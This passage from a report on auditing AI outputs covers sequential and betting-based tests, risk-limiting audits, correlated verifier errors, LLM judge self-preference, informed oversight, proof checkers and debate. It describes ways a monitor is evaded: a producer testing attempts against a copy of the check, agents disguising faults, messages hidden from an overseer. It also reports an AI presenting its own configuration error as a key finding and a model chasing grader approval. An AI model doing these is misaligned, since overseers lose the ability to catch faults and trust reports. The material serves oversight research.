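Their simulations audited each of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad artificial reports 20 times per setting and assumed that every check was correct. If reviewers missed 10% of the false claims they checked, bad 10-claim reports would pass 28% of the time instead of 22%, and bad 80-claim reports 89% instead of 88%. Misses make little difference to the long reports because reviewers rarely check a false claim in them. Unlike the artificial reports, real ones may also have claims of unequal importance or errors that occur together.

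### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An overseer who fixes the sample size in advance may go on checking long after the answer is clear. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered a problem of this kind as wartime analysts for the US government. The problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine whether to continue. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the standard test.

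*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the sequential probability ratio test to AI agents. Suppose an agent should complete 90% of its tasks, and the overseer wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 80%. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. After each task, the overseer updates a score, which is the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 80%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The overseer fails the agent if the score reaches 18 and passes it if the score drops to about 0.105. An agent that failed its first five tasks would therefore fail the test, and one that completed its first 20 would pass.

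A test of fixed size would need about 110 runs to achieve the same error rates. *AgentAssay* reports that Wald's test needs 52 runs on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases, so the second figure is too low, but the test still needs only about half as many runs as one of fixed size. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case. If the true success rate is between 80% and 90%, Wald's test takes longer, up to about 80 runs on average.

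A sequential test can stop early if it finds many faults, but under the rule of three it still takes about 300 clean checks to show that a fault rate is below 1%.

### Why a fair bet can stop at any time

Many ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee if someone looks at the results as they come in and stops when they look convincing. A researcher who keeps checking long enough can get a "significant" result by chance alone. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. The paper describes tests based on bets that keep their guarantee even when researchers do this.

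Suppose the overseer wants to show that the fault rate is below 1%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next randomly chosen output is sound, at odds that would be fair if the fault rate were exactly 1%. If the overseer stakes all its money each time, a sound output multiplies that money by 1/0.99 and a faulty one reduces it to zero. After 299 sound outputs in a row, the overseer has just over $20.

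If the fault rate is 1% or more, these bets are fair at best, so the overseer can't end with more than $1 on average, however it bets and whenever it stops. Let *P* be the chance that its money ever reaches $20. If it always stopped on reaching $20, it would end with at least $20 × *P* on average. This can't exceed $1, so *P* is at most 5%.

Because the argument holds for every stopping rule, the overseer can look at the results after each check, stop at any time, or extend the sample. If its money ever reaches $20, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%.

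If the overseer stakes all its money each time, it needs 299 clean checks to reach $20, the same number as under the rule of three, but a single fault loses it all. If it stakes half its money each time, it needs 595 clean checks, but it can survive one fault and still reach $20 after 734 checks in total. It must choose each stake before seeing the result of that check.

### Risk-limiting audits

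Election officials use sequential tests to confirm results without counting every ballot by hand. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and examine them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) explains that such audits generally test the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong. The audit never changes a correct outcome, and if the reported winner is wrong, it corrects the result with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the *risk limit*.

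*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) builds such audits from bets like the one above. Officials can keep sampling after the audit has confirmed the result, or switch to a full hand count, without raising the risk.

The number of ballots officials need to check depends on the margin and on what they can compare. In an example from Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, Alice has 10,000 votes, Bob has 9,000, and another 1,000 ballot cards have no valid vote. With a 5% risk limit, officials who can compare each paper card with the machine's record of that card need to examine about 125 cards if the machine made no errors. If they can only read the paper, they need about 2,300 on average, because a card marked for Bob doesn't indicate a counting error. Halving the margin would roughly double the first number and quadruple the second.

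The company in the running example could adopt a similar rule for its 9,000 unflagged changes. It would keep checking until it had strong evidence that the fault rate was below 2.8%, or had checked them all. If the fault rate was actually higher, the chance of stopping early would be at most 5%. But the company must be willing to pay up to $450,000 for a full review. An election audit can confirm the winner even if the machine misread some ballots. Similarly, this guarantee covers only the overall fault rate, so a single planted vulnerability would probably get through.

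Betting also lets an auditor search for weaknesses. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the claim that an AI system performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of cases. The auditor picks a suspicious group, bets that the system will do badly on a random case from it, and can switch to another group at any time. Suppose the claim is that the system gets at least 80% right in every group, and the auditor bets as if the figure were 50%. Each error then multiplies the auditor's money by 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.625. Four errors in a row turn $1 into $39, which is enough to reject the claim.

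Zhou and colleagues report that such audits sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Because the auditor hand-picks these cases, they can't show how well the system performs on average. Estimating that requires random checks or a correction for how the auditor chose the cases. Finding no weak group is evidence of a robust system only if the auditor would have found one that existed. The test also ignores groups below a chosen size, so it doesn't protect against a failure that occurs only in one rare situation.

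### Are better models harder to audit?

An overseer who uses an AI system's stated confidence to judge risk needs to know how accurate that confidence is. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) examines how many labelled answers (answers known to be right or wrong) it takes to find out. The paper is about *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, not the error rate. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time when it claims 90% confidence has a gap of 10 percentage points at that level.

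Let ε be the error rate, *m* the number of labelled answers, and *L* the steepest rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. If the auditor takes answers as they come, which Wang calls passive verification, no method can guarantee an estimate of the calibration error more precise than about

(*L*ε/*m*)<sup>1/3</sup>,

leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The auditor has to group answers by confidence. In wide groups, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, while narrow groups contain too few answers to measure the gap. The cube root comes from the best compromise between the two.

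In active verification, the auditor chooses which confidence levels to sample. The auditor can first find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level, then use the remaining labels to measure the gap where the direction is clear. The limit is then about √(ε/*m*) and no longer depends on *L*.

Both limits fall as errors become rarer, but more slowly than the error rate itself. It therefore takes more labels to detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. With *L* = 1 and constants ignored:

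| Error rate | Labels needed, passive | Labels needed, active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With far fewer than 1/ε labels, the auditor would probably see no errors, and no method could detect a gap of this size. At a 1% error rate and $50 per label, 1/ε labels (100) cost $5,000, while 1/ε² labels (10,000) cost $500,000. Wang tested active verification on three language models with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With 2,000 labels, the estimates were off by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points.

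Wang also proves that without any labels, the worst-case error stays large no matter how many answers the auditor examines, because a model's outputs can look the same whether or not its confidence is justified. Wang extends this result to AI judges, which seems too strong, because a judge that can work out the right answers itself supplies labels, even if some are wrong.

The boldest claim is that every frontier model has passed a "verification horizon", the model size above which passive verification no longer works with the labels available. The claim relies on an assumed law that a model's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of its number of parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, the law gives an error rate of about 0.00016%, but Wang measured 16% on MMLU, about 100,000 times higher. The horizon is 10 million parameters in the paper's text but 14,000 in its table, which matches the formula.

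With the measured error rate in place of the assumed one, the same formula requires only about 55 labels for this model. MMLU's 14,042 questions would become too few for passive verification once the error rate fell to about 1%. So the claim about frontier models doesn't follow, although it does follow that auditing requires more labels as errors become rarer.

Another of Wang's results doesn't depend on the assumed law. In 23% of 64 comparisons between models, the published accuracy scores were too close, or nearly too close, for the test to separate the models. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, but the arithmetic applies to newer ones too. On a test with 198 questions, two models that get about half of them right need to differ by more than about 7 percentage points for the test to separate them.

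### How long a result stays valid

A sample describes the system that produced it, on the tasks it had at the time. Suppose a company makes 30 random checks a week and its supplier replaces the AI model every eight weeks. The company can then collect at most 240 checks on any one model, so even if it finds no faults, it can't show that the fault rate is below 1.25%. To show a lower rate, it must make more checks each week or assume that the new model is no worse than the old one.

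When calibration drifts gradually, Wang calculates how long an audit stays valid by dividing the error the overseer can tolerate by the rate of drift. If calibration can drift by 1 percentage point a month and the overseer can tolerate an error of 2 points, an audit is valid for two months. For financial trading, with a drift of 10 points a week and a tolerance of 1 point, it is valid for about 17 hours. These drift rates are assumptions, and a model update can make an audit obsolete immediately.

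After an update, it may be enough to measure only what has changed. Wang says this could cut the number of labels a thousandfold if the change is a tenth of the tolerated error, but by the paper's own formula, a smaller change takes more labels to measure. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to *L*, so the overseer saves labels when the change varies less steeply with confidence than the original gap did. If it is a tenth as steep, a tenth of the labels are enough.

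The overseer can also keep sampling and use a sequential test to detect when the fault rate rises. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to methods that react only to shifts that harm performance, so that a harmless shift in the tasks doesn't trigger an expensive investigation. But if the company's fault rate jumped from 1% to 5%, a betting test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need at least 73 random checks on average to detect it, even if the bet began just as the rate changed. At 30 checks a week, that would take about two and a half weeks, and the agents would produce about 1,200 faulty changes in that time.

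## How the quality of the check limits the guarantee

A bigger budget allows more checks, but another check helps only if it catches faults the earlier ones missed. The value-of-information rule for a single output used only one miss rate, *m*. When an overseer checks the same output several times, the benefit also depends on whether the checks miss the same faults.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults.

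Now suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause. Perhaps both reviewers learned from the same manual, which leaves out one type of fault. Then 5% of all faults get past both reviewers every time. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, so each must miss a share *r* of the other 95%, where

0.05 + 0.95*r* = 0.10.

This gives *r* ≈ 5.3%. The share of faults that pass both checks is

0.05 + 0.95*r*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 5.26%,

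over five times the figure for independent checks. With *k* checks, *r*<sup>*k*</sup> replaces *r*<sup>2</sup> and soon becomes negligible, but the 5% stays:

| Checks per output | Faults that pass, independent misses | Faults that pass, half the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Even if the company in the running example had reviewers like these check all 10,000 weekly changes any number of times, five of the 100 faults would still get through and cost the company $10,000 a week.

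Shared misses also make each extra check less cost-effective. After one check of the 1,000 flagged changes, 928 remain, including eight faulty ones. Checking those again costs $46,400. If misses are independent, the second check catches 7.2 more faults, so it pays for itself if a fault costs at least about $6,400. If half the misses are shared, it catches 3.8, and the break-even cost per fault rises to about $12,200. For a third check, the break-even cost is about $64,000 with independent misses and $232,000 with half of them shared.

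A weaker check can be the better choice if it has different blind spots. A reviewer who misses 40% of faults, independently of the first reviewer, leaves 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% undetected, less than the 5.26% left by the second expert.

The overseer can't detect the shared misses by comparing the two reviewers' findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice, and the same method works for faults if the reviewers are independent. Of the 80 faults in the flagged changes, each reviewer finds 72, and they have an average of 64.8 in common. This gives the correct total, 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80. If half the misses are shared, the reviewers have about 68 findings in common and the estimate falls to 76. It leaves out the four faults that neither reviewer can find. The company could test its reviewers by planting known faults, but it can only plant kinds that somebody has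 thought of.

### What another AI verifier adds

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, measured how much repeated verdicts from AI verifiers help when their errors are correlated. They first simulated 512 yes-or-no items with five verdicts per item, each wrong 35% of the time. Taking the majority raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items) from 65.8% to 77.4%. When each verdict was wrong 65% of the time, taking the majority lowered balanced accuracy from 35.9% to 23.6%.

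Hu and colleagues then made the other four verdicts copy the first one some of the time. The majority was more accurate than a single verdict by 11.0 percentage points with no copying, by 6.0 points when the four were copies about half the time, and by zero when they always were. As copying increased, the verdicts agreed more often, but their agreement was a weaker sign that they were right. With no copying, at least four of the five verdicts agreed on 49% of items, and the verdict they agreed on was right for 89% of those items. When the four always copied the first, all five agreed on every item and were right 66% of the time.

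Real verifiers showed a similar pattern. Five calls to verifiers whose errors had little in common gave a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, while five calls to verifiers with a common source of error cost almost the same and gave 72.2%. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have preferred the second group, which agreed strongly enough to settle 90% of the items, compared with 59% for the first. But the second group was right on only 75% of the items it settled, compared with 92% for the first.

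Hu and colleagues also estimated how much a further verdict adds to what the earlier ones have already revealed:

| Extra verdict from | Overlap in errors | Gain from the extra verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 0.78 | 0.0126 |
| Another model in the same family | 0.54 | 0.0462 |
| A model from a different family | 0.32 | 0.0913 |

Asking a model from a different family was therefore worth about seven times as much as asking the same model again. The allocation rule uses such estimates to pick the verifier that adds the most new information per unit of cost, after a deduction for uncertainty in the estimate. It stops when confidence is high enough or when no remaining verifier would add enough information.

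With a total of 5,120 calls, balanced accuracy was 60.5% at one call per item, 63.8% at five calls per item, and 65.4% under the allocation rule, which averaged 3.4 calls. These percentages apply only to items that received a verdict, and one call per item covers all 5,120 items, while the allocation rule covers 1,497. When the verdicts served as rewards for training another model, accuracy mattered more than coverage. The trained model scored 0.583 with one call per item, 0.615 with five, and 0.642 with the allocation rule. An overseer who has to accept or reject every item might still prefer the wider coverage.

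The rule uses items with known answers to identify which verifiers share errors. Hu and colleagues warn that a new cause of shared errors could go unnoticed if it left the visible pattern of verdicts unchanged.

### Models that judge their own work

The most extreme case of a shared blind spot is a model that checks its own output. Recent models still produce plenty of faults to catch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

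In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same model would probably have approved the finding on a second look, since it had already missed the mistake once.

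Models that act as judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. An older study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4 and two weaker models on summaries and found the strongest self-preference when the alternative was written by a human.

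Using a better judge doesn't reliably remove self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's overall quality and its bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both good at telling better answers from worse ones, and about equally so, but LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down. Using a different model from the same family may not help either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

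These studies measure taste as much as error, and a biased judge may still catch most faults. A more direct test appears in MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research newsletter. Experimenters gave small language models a hidden quirk, to do with either Italian food or submarines. They then used "oracles", models that put another model's internal activity into words, to help an AI investigator find the quirk. Approximate detection accuracy depended heavily on which model the oracle came from:

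| Oracle built from | Italian-food quirk | Submarine quirk |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the Italian-food quirk | 19% | 70% |
| The model with the submarine quirk | 57% | 3% |
| A model with neither quirk | 65% | 70% |

Each oracle could detect the other quirk but could barely detect its own. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

### When the producer searches for what the check misses

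This report has so far assumed that the faults in outputs don't depend on the check. But training an AI system to earn high ratings encourages it to produce whatever the overseer will approve, including outputs with faults the overseer can't see. Christiano discussed this problem as "adequate oversight" and "informed oversight".

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts at a hard task are sound, and the check passes every sound attempt and 10% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 sound ones and 99 faulty ones would pass. If the agent submits its first attempt, the overseer accepts a faulty output 9.9% of the time. If the agent can test attempts against a copy of the check and submit the first that passes, the overseer accepts every submission, and 91% of them (99 out of 109) are faulty. The same check now misses all of the faulty outputs it receives, rather than 10% of them.

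This breaks the assumption, in both the break-even rule and the deterrence condition for audits, that *m* is fixed. It also undermines the online-learning guarantees, which require the overseer to answer correctly whenever the system queries them. Training can have the same effect without any deliberate search, because it strengthens whatever behaviour the check lets through. As an informal example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds a recent OpenAI model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

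An overseer can be unsafe to rely on even if it is more capable than the agent it checks. *Informed oversight* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) considers an overseer B that scores the outputs of a less capable agent A. Rewarding A with B's scores works if the scores are "efficient" relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict where B's estimates will be wrong. This condition can fail because A may know something about how it made the output that B doesn't.

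In one of Taylor's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of the grid. B wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions won't match A's partial grid, so B can't tell whether it can be completed. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to give all the pictures the same score, so it must either reward pictures that contain messages or withhold the reward from pictures that don't.

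Shlegeris's overseer could understand any single action after enough study, but in Taylor's examples, further study of the output may be hopeless, whatever resources the overseer has. Taylor suggests letting B see A's reasoning as well as its output, but B must then understand how A works, and Taylor would prefer a method that assumed less. B can solve the Sudoku case by demanding the whole grid, which takes a minute to verify, but nothing so simple works for the cat pictures.

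### A cheap test that no wrong answer can beat

For some tasks, the overseer can choose a check whose miss rate is low for every wrong answer, including one designed to deceive. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described an example in the 1970s.

Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The textbook method of multiplying them takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In Freivalds' test, the overseer instead picks a random list *v* of *n* zeros and ones, each equally likely, and checks whether

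*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

This needs only three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> steps. If *C* is right, the two sides always match.

If *C* is wrong, the table of errors *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> in some row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dv* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dv* equals *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub> plus terms that don't involve *v*<sub>*j*</sub>. With the other entries of *v* fixed, changing *v*<sub>*j*</sub> from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*<sub>*ij*</sub>, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The test therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2.

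For example, take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. With *v* = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With *v* = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Two of the four possible lists catch the error.

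If the answer is wrong, the chance that 20 trials with fresh random lists all miss the error is at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Ten more trials reduce it to about one in a billion. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 trials take about 0.6% as many multiplications as the textbook method.

The trials don't all miss the same errors, because the overseer draws the random list *v* for each one after the system has committed to an answer. If the system had the list in advance, it could put its errors in columns where *v* is zero, and repeating the test with the same list would never reveal them. The guarantee covers only whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, not whether those were the right matrices to multiply.

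### Proof checkers and what they leave to people

A proof checker gives similar protection for mathematics and for software that comes with a proof. The producer writes every step in a formal language, and a program verifies that each follows from the rules. It doesn't matter how persuasive the proof looks or who wrote it. The overseer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim it wants proved.

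For example, suppose the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and that is easy to prove. The requirement should also have included the condition that the output contain the same items as the input.

For example, in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, which took its models three hours each on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% came with code in Lean, the proof language most popular among mathematicians. OpenAI has since retracted three manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

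Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns readers to compare the formal statement with the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who assumed that a manuscript's Lean code covered its main theorem would have been wrong in roughly one case in eight.

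Small slips in a statement matter too. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so this version is false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement true but much easier than intended is more dangerous, because the proof checker will accept a proof of it.

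For advanced mathematics, even reading a theorem's statement takes a lot of work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom formalised a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and a careful reader would need 56 hours to read them at 100 lines an hour. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

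The computing can also be expensive. To compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Proof checkers can also have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers had to fix one that affected the soundness of the checker itself. But the risk from such bugs is small compared with the risk that a human referee misses a sign error.

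Writing the proof is often the largest part of the work. The *verification burden* is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. For seL4, the core of an operating system, the proofs took about 20 person-years and writing the program would take an estimated four, so the burden was about five. An overseer with a smaller budget than the producer can't do that much work, but it can refuse any output that arrives without a proof, which leaves the work to the producer. AI is making this demand more reasonable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

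In the running example, the company could require proofs that a code change never exposes a customer's password, but it would struggle to write a formal statement that a change does what the customer hoped for.

### Debate with few human judgements

Many tasks have no formal statement because they rely on human judgement at every step. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, a way to check such work with very few human judgements.

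Suppose that assessing a large report properly takes a million small steps, such as checking whether a source supports a sentence, and that a person could judge any one of them. One AI model carries out the steps by predicting the person's judgements, then announces the result. A second model does the same and objects if it gets a different result. The first must then commit to its intermediate results, and the two repeatedly halve the disputed part, as in Christiano's scheme for betting on sub-claims, until the person has only one step to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove limits on how much work each party must do.

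The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The number of judgements the person makes doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, and the honest model needs only somewhat more computation than the procedure itself. In the original version of debate, the honest model might have needed an impossibly large amount of computation.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody can specify a procedure of small steps that leads to the right answer.
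- An honest model can carry out the whole procedure, including predicting the person's judgements.
- The two models really compete, so that one of them exposes the other's errors.
- If the person's judgements vary at random, the result isn't too sensitive to small changes in how likely each judgement is. The more sensitive it is, the more judgements the person must make.

Under these assumptions, the debate gives the answer the person would reach by judging all million steps. If the person would consistently misjudge a step, the debate reproduces that mistake.

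Requiring the honest model to be able to carry out the procedure also rules out what may be the hardest case, *obfuscated arguments*. Beth Barnes and Christiano described these in 2020 as long arguments with a false conclusion where neither side can find the faulty step. For example, a dishonest model might claim that a 600-digit number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The honest model can show by a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But it can't identify which without finding a factor, and that may be too hard for any computer. If just one range contains a factor, a judge who examined 1,000 ranges at random would have a 0.1% chance of picking it, even if examining a range were easy.

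In this example, the honest model can win by presenting the quick test instead. The objection is most serious when the model has no such alternative and can only complain that the argument is untrustworthy. Always accepting that complaint would mean rejecting long arguments that are sound, but a judge who never accepted it could be led to almost any conclusion.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a variant in which the second model gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw. The first model then has to show that some of those probabilities are wrong. If the second model can't locate the error among a million claims, it can give each one a small chance of being wrong. This works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. When an argument has a million steps that must all be right, its conclusion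 usually does depend on them.

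## Adaptive spot-checking compared with simpler rules

In the running example, checking the 1,000 flagged code changes saves far more than checking 1,000 at random. An overseer may do even better by using the results of earlier checks to choose later ones. Tests of this adaptive spot-checking show large gains over random checks in some settings, but smaller gains over a simple fixed rule, and sometimes none.

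### The procedure

A typical version has five steps:

1. Score each output with the risk signal.
2. Check every output that scores above a threshold.
3. Check each of the others with a small, known probability.
4. Use the results to improve the scores.
5. Raise the threshold if spending is ahead of the budget, and lower it if spending is behind.

With a budget of 1,200 checks a week, the company could reserve 200 for step 3 and set the threshold so that about 10% of recent changes exceed it. Halfway through the week's 10,000 changes, it should have made about 600 checks. If it has made 700, it raises the threshold.

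*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses human annotators to correct a language model's labels. It begins with a random sample because there are no results to learn from yet. It then trains a model to predict where the labels are least reliable and directs more of the annotators' work there. It also mixes in some uniform sampling so that every item has some chance of being selected.

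The random share can also grow when something looks wrong. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a cheap AI judge scores everything and a stronger one checks a sample, to detect whether the system or the cheap judge has changed. As in the betting tests described earlier, the evidence is imaginary money, which grows as signs of a change accumulate. If *W* is the money so far and *A* is the amount that triggers an alarm, the chance of a strong check is

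π = π<sub>0</sub> + (1 − π<sub>0</sub>) × min(*W*/*A*, 1).

With a minimum π<sub>0</sub> of 2% and an alarm at $20, the chance is 51% once the money reaches $10. The cheap judge's scores don't affect this chance, because the judge may miss the change that matters.

### Weighting the results

Adaptive checks cover an unrepresentative set of outputs. If the company checks all 1,000 flagged changes and a random 200 of the other 9,000, it finds about 80 faults in 1,200 checks, assuming for now that reviewers never miss a fault. That is a fault rate of 6.7% among the checked changes, while the true rate across all 10,000 is 1%.

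To correct this, the company can divide each result by the probability that it would check that output. A flagged change was certain to get a check, so a fault there counts once. An unflagged change had one chance in 45, so a fault there counts 45 times. If *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, π<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of a check, and ξ<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the check takes place and 0 if not, the estimated error rate for *n* outputs is

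(1/*n*) Σ ξ<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>.

The average value of ξ<sub>*i*</sub>/π<sub>*i*</sub> is π<sub>*i*</sub> × 1/π<sub>*i*</sub> = 1, so each output contributes *y*<sub>*i*</sub> on average and the estimate is unbiased. In the example, each of the 20 unflagged faults has a 1 in 45 chance of counting as 45, so together they contribute 20 on average.

This weighting works even if the probabilities of checking answers depend on earlier results, as long as the overseer sets each probability before making the check and none is zero. One strategy in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is to have people label only the answers a language model is least confident in. The other answers then have no chance of being checked, so no weighting can correct for errors among them.

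An unbiased estimate may still be far off. In about 64% of weeks, the 200 random checks include no faults, and the company estimates 80 faults in total. If they include one, the estimate is 125. The weighting also doesn't correct for faults that reviewers miss. With a 10% miss rate, the estimate averages 90 instead of 100.

### What the random share buys

With that miss rate, the 200 random checks cost $10,000 a week and catch about 0.4 faults, which saves $800, for a net cost of $9,200. The checks find no faults in two weeks out of three. Even in those weeks, by the rule of three, the error rate among the unflagged changes could be as high as about 1.5%, or about 135 faults.

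Random checks help the company find out that its risk signal has stopped working. If the AI agents started disguising 56% of the faults that the signal would have flagged, as in the earlier illustration, the company's weekly costs would rise by about $79,000, and the random checks would find about 1.3 faults a week instead of 0.4. One week's results would be weak evidence of a change, but over ten weeks the company would find about 13 faults instead of four. A year of random checks has a net cost of about $478,000, roughly what the broken signal would cost in six weeks.

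A sudden failure is much easier to detect. If a common cause spoiled all 9,000 unflagged changes, the first few random checks would almost certainly reveal it, and the company could avoid most of an $18 million loss. Fewer than 200 checks would be enough for that purpose alone. The random checks also give producers some reason to take care with changes the signal wouldn't flag.

### Catching faults and counting them

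The best choice of which outputs to check depends on whether the goal is to catch faults or to estimate how many there are. For an estimate, the chance of checking an output should be proportional to the typical size of the error in predicting whether it is faulty. In the running example, a flagged change should therefore be about six times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one, whereas checking every flagged change and 200 of the others makes it 45 times as likely.

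| How the company uses 1,200 checks | Faults caught | Standard deviation of the estimated number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 flagged changes and 200 others | 72 | 30 |
| 1,200 changes at random | 11 | 27 |
| 468 flagged changes and 732 others | 35 | 18 |

The standard deviations are again calculated on the assumption that reviewers miss nothing. The policy that catches the most faults gives the least precise estimate, slightly worse than checking at random.

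Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès developed the general method, *active statistical inference*, in 2024. It starts from a model's prediction *f*<sub>*i*</sub> for every item and uses the checks to correct the predictions:

(1/*n*) Σ [*f*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*i*</sub>) ξ<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>].

If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the estimate varies little. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) contrasts adaptive auditing with methods that use predictions to improve an estimate but not to choose which items people label. Those methods may waste labels on items the model already gets right.

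Dividing by a small probability can distort the estimate. Suppose the model rates a change as very likely to be sound, so the company checks it with a probability of one in 1,000. If the check finds a fault, that fault counts as 1,000 faults, ten times the true total for the week.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated the approval rate for Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey taken after the 2020 US election, treating most of the answers as unknown until the method selected them. When they trained the prediction model on little data, choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave noisier estimates than choosing them at random. As the training data increased, choosing by uncertainty gradually became less noisy than random sampling.

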